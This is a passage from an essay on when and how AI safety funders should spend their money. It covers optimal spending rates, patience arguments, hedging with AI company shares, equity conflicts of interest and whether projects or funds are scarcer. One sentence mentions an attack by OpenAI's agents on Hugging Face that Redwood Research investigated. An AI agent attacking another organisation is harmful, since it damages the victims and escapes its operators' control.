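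A large AI safety research programme needs experienced researchers and a good idea of which questions to ask. A funder that saves everything for the final year before transformative AI may be unable to buy either.

On the other hand, money might buy far more once AI can do the research itself. Suppose TAI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a dollar spent after it arrives does *k* times as much good as a dollar spent today. Waiting a year then pays if

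(1 + *g*) × (0.9 + 0.1*k*) > 1

The 11% rule assumes that *k*, the share of its usefulness that money keeps, is zero. With 5% growth, waiting is better than spending now if money keeps a little over half its usefulness (*k* above about 0.52).

Now suppose that in one in four cases, AI systems spend several months able to do safety research but not yet too dangerous to control, and that a dollar buys 20 times as much research during this period. In the other cases money becomes useless. Then *k* is 5, and waiting does 40% more good than spending now, even if the fund earns nothing. If the chance of such a period is only one in 20, *k* is 1, and waiting with a fund that earns nothing does as much good as spending now.

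Nobody has good evidence on how likely that is. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own use, or charge so much that the twentyfold advantage disappears. A funder trying to spend billions in a few months would also run into diminishing returns quickly. Keeping some money in reserve makes sense, but the reserve is worth much more if earlier grants have paid people to work out what research to buy and how to check it.

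### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022) combined several of these considerations in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Their model treats all AI safety funders as one funder with a stock of money that earns interest. The funder can spend on research or on influence, such as good relationships with AI companies and governments.

In the model, spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Both stocks shrink over time because research goes out of date and people in important positions move on. The chance that AGI goes well depends on the size of both stocks when it arrives. The model can also include a "fire alarm", a moment when funders realise that AGI is close and can spend much of what they have left. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged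 over the possible arrival dates.

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their money each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that the actual rate was at most 3%. Shorter AGI timelines favour a higher rate because money left unspent when AGI arrives is mostly wasted.

Suppose a fund earns 5% a year and AGI arrives without warning after ten years. A funder who spends 3% at the start of each year will have spent about a third of the original sum and still have 20% more than it started with. A funder who spends 20% a year will have spent slightly more than the original sum and have 17% of that sum left. If AGI takes forty years instead, the second funder will have almost nothing left for the last few decades, so a funder who expects AGI to come late has good reason to spend more slowly.

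The best schedule was usually only 5–15% better than spending just the interest. Choosing good projects probably matters more than getting the spending rate exactly right, since one safety project can easily be several times as useful as another. The inputs are also hard to measure, especially how fast research loses its value and how much influence money can buy.

Some funders have been moving in the direction Cook and Corlouer recommended. Tuna said on the website of Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", one fast enough to use up their fortune. That rate covers all their giving, so it doesn't show whether AI safety funders as a group now spend as fast as the model suggests.

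### Trammell and Ord on patience

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for waiting to give. Most people would rather have money now than later, so investors earn a return for waiting. A philanthropist who cares equally about people alive today and people alive in a century can earn that return without minding the delay.

In *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell modelled funders who support the same cause but differ in how patient they are. In the simplest version, only the impatient funders pay for the early work. The patient funders let their money grow in the meantime, then pay for all the later work.

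Suppose investments earn 5% a year and doing the same amount of good becomes 3% more expensive each year, as poor people get richer and the cheapest opportunities disappear. Waiting gains about 2% a year, so after a century each original dollar does about seven times as much good. But the gain disappears if there is more than about a 2% chance each year that the money becomes useless. TAI could cause this, but a government might also seize the fund, or its later managers might stop caring about its purpose. Trammell's argument therefore fails in this example on any of the AI forecasts discussed above, unless money stays useful after TAI.

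The expected wave of AI donations also reverses the order in his simplest version. Established funders expect newcomers to have more money later, so even a patient established funder has reason to pay for the early work.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers when to work rather than when to spend. People can see a danger more clearly when it is close, so work on the details of a particular risk is often more useful later. Other work is better done early. A field can change direction more easily before it has built much, skills learned early are useful for longer, and early recruits have time to recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working only in the last year can't replace ten people working for ten years.

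In 2014, Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, improving skills and growing the field, with more research on specific risks afterwards. By his timetable, funders should now be paying for more of this research, and forecasts of transformative AI in the next few years make that more urgent.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A funder can save money for next year but can't save the hours a researcher doesn't work. Training researchers is also an investment, so a patient funder should compare its return with that of shares. Open Philanthropy's early grant to MATS may have been a better investment than any share portfolio, though many later grants also helped MATS grow.

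### AI shares as a hedge

Some investments are worth more in the scenarios where a funder needs the money. If AI advances quickly, shares in AI companies will probably rise, and safety work may also be more urgent. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran called buying such investments "mission hedging" in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). An environmental foundation, for example, might buy oil shares so that it has more to spend if people burn more oil.

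Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a funder has one dollar to invest:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Later value of AI shares | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Later value of ordinary shares | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Good done by each dollar spent on safety | 5 | 1 |

Both investments are worth $1.25 on average, but AI shares produce an average of 5.25 units of good (0.5 × 2 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1), compared with 3.75 for ordinary shares.

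The advantage of AI shares can disappear if other safety donors own them too. Suppose fast progress triples the field's total money and slow progress halves it. With logarithmic returns, each dollar then does a third as much good in the fast scenario (1.67 units instead of 5) and twice as much in the slow one (2 instead of 1). Under these assumptions, AI shares produce 2.17 units on average, compared with 2.29 for ordinary shares.

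Much of the money expected for AI safety is in AI shares, so a donor who isn't connected to AI companies may do more good by holding something else. Safety groups would then still have some funding if AI shares crash. Holding AI shares as a hedge against fast AI progress also fails if that progress makes money useless before the funder can sell.

### The conflict of interest and the equity rule

Owning AI shares gives a safety funder a financial reason to oppose a pause or strict regulation, and critics can point to this even if the funder never acts on it. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving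 had granted Redwood $36 million.

A non-profit now holds the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna used to own personally. If it keeps the shares, the amount it can give away will still depend on Anthropic's share price.

Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for its own investments in October 2026. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies because some important AI safety and biosecurity work happens there. Its standard practice is now to pass any shares it receives from these investments straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation reported that the rule is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, since by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies. The foundation doesn't expect any cash from the shares for some time.

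The rule removes the hedge, because if shares that Coefficient Giving received in an AI safety company were eventually worth $100 million, the money would go to bed nets just when safety work might need it most. At the Congo grant's estimated cost per death averted, that money would still save about 24,000 lives. Since much other AI wealth would likely be available in that scenario, more trustworthy policy advice seems worth losing the hedge.

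However, the rule covers only shares that Coefficient Giving gets from its own investments, so it doesn't remove the incentive created by donors who will give more if Anthropic does well. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but if Anthropic's staff become major donors, outsiders will reasonably want to see Coefficient Giving support policies that could lower the company's share price.

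### Are projects scarcer than money?

The case for spending quickly is weaker if there is nothing good to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives and describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A funder short of money would have little reason to look for founders to start more projects. Kumar Garg, whose non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

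The invitation is only modest evidence of a shortage, since any funder would like better founders, no matter how much money it has. Coefficient Giving has also found enough projects to fund that its spending on technical AI safety and related work is on course to nearly triple in a year. But that growth, together with the shortage of staff time, suggests that people who can design and run large projects are now harder to find than money.

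Donors to malaria work, by contrast, have little reason to wait for better opportunities. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) claims that the charity could use an extra $4–5 billion over six years, or at least $670 million a year. The foundation has an obvious interest in saying so, but it would be buying more of what it already knows how to buy.

A donor to AI safety who can't find a good project this year can save most of the money and spend the rest now on training, new organisations and finding founders. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year eventually went to AI safety, that would be more than three times what Coefficient Giving is on track to spend on it in 2026. Many Anthropic employees will be free to sell or donate most of their shares in spring 2027, so a new organisation that wants to be ready for their money has only a few months to hire its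 first staff.
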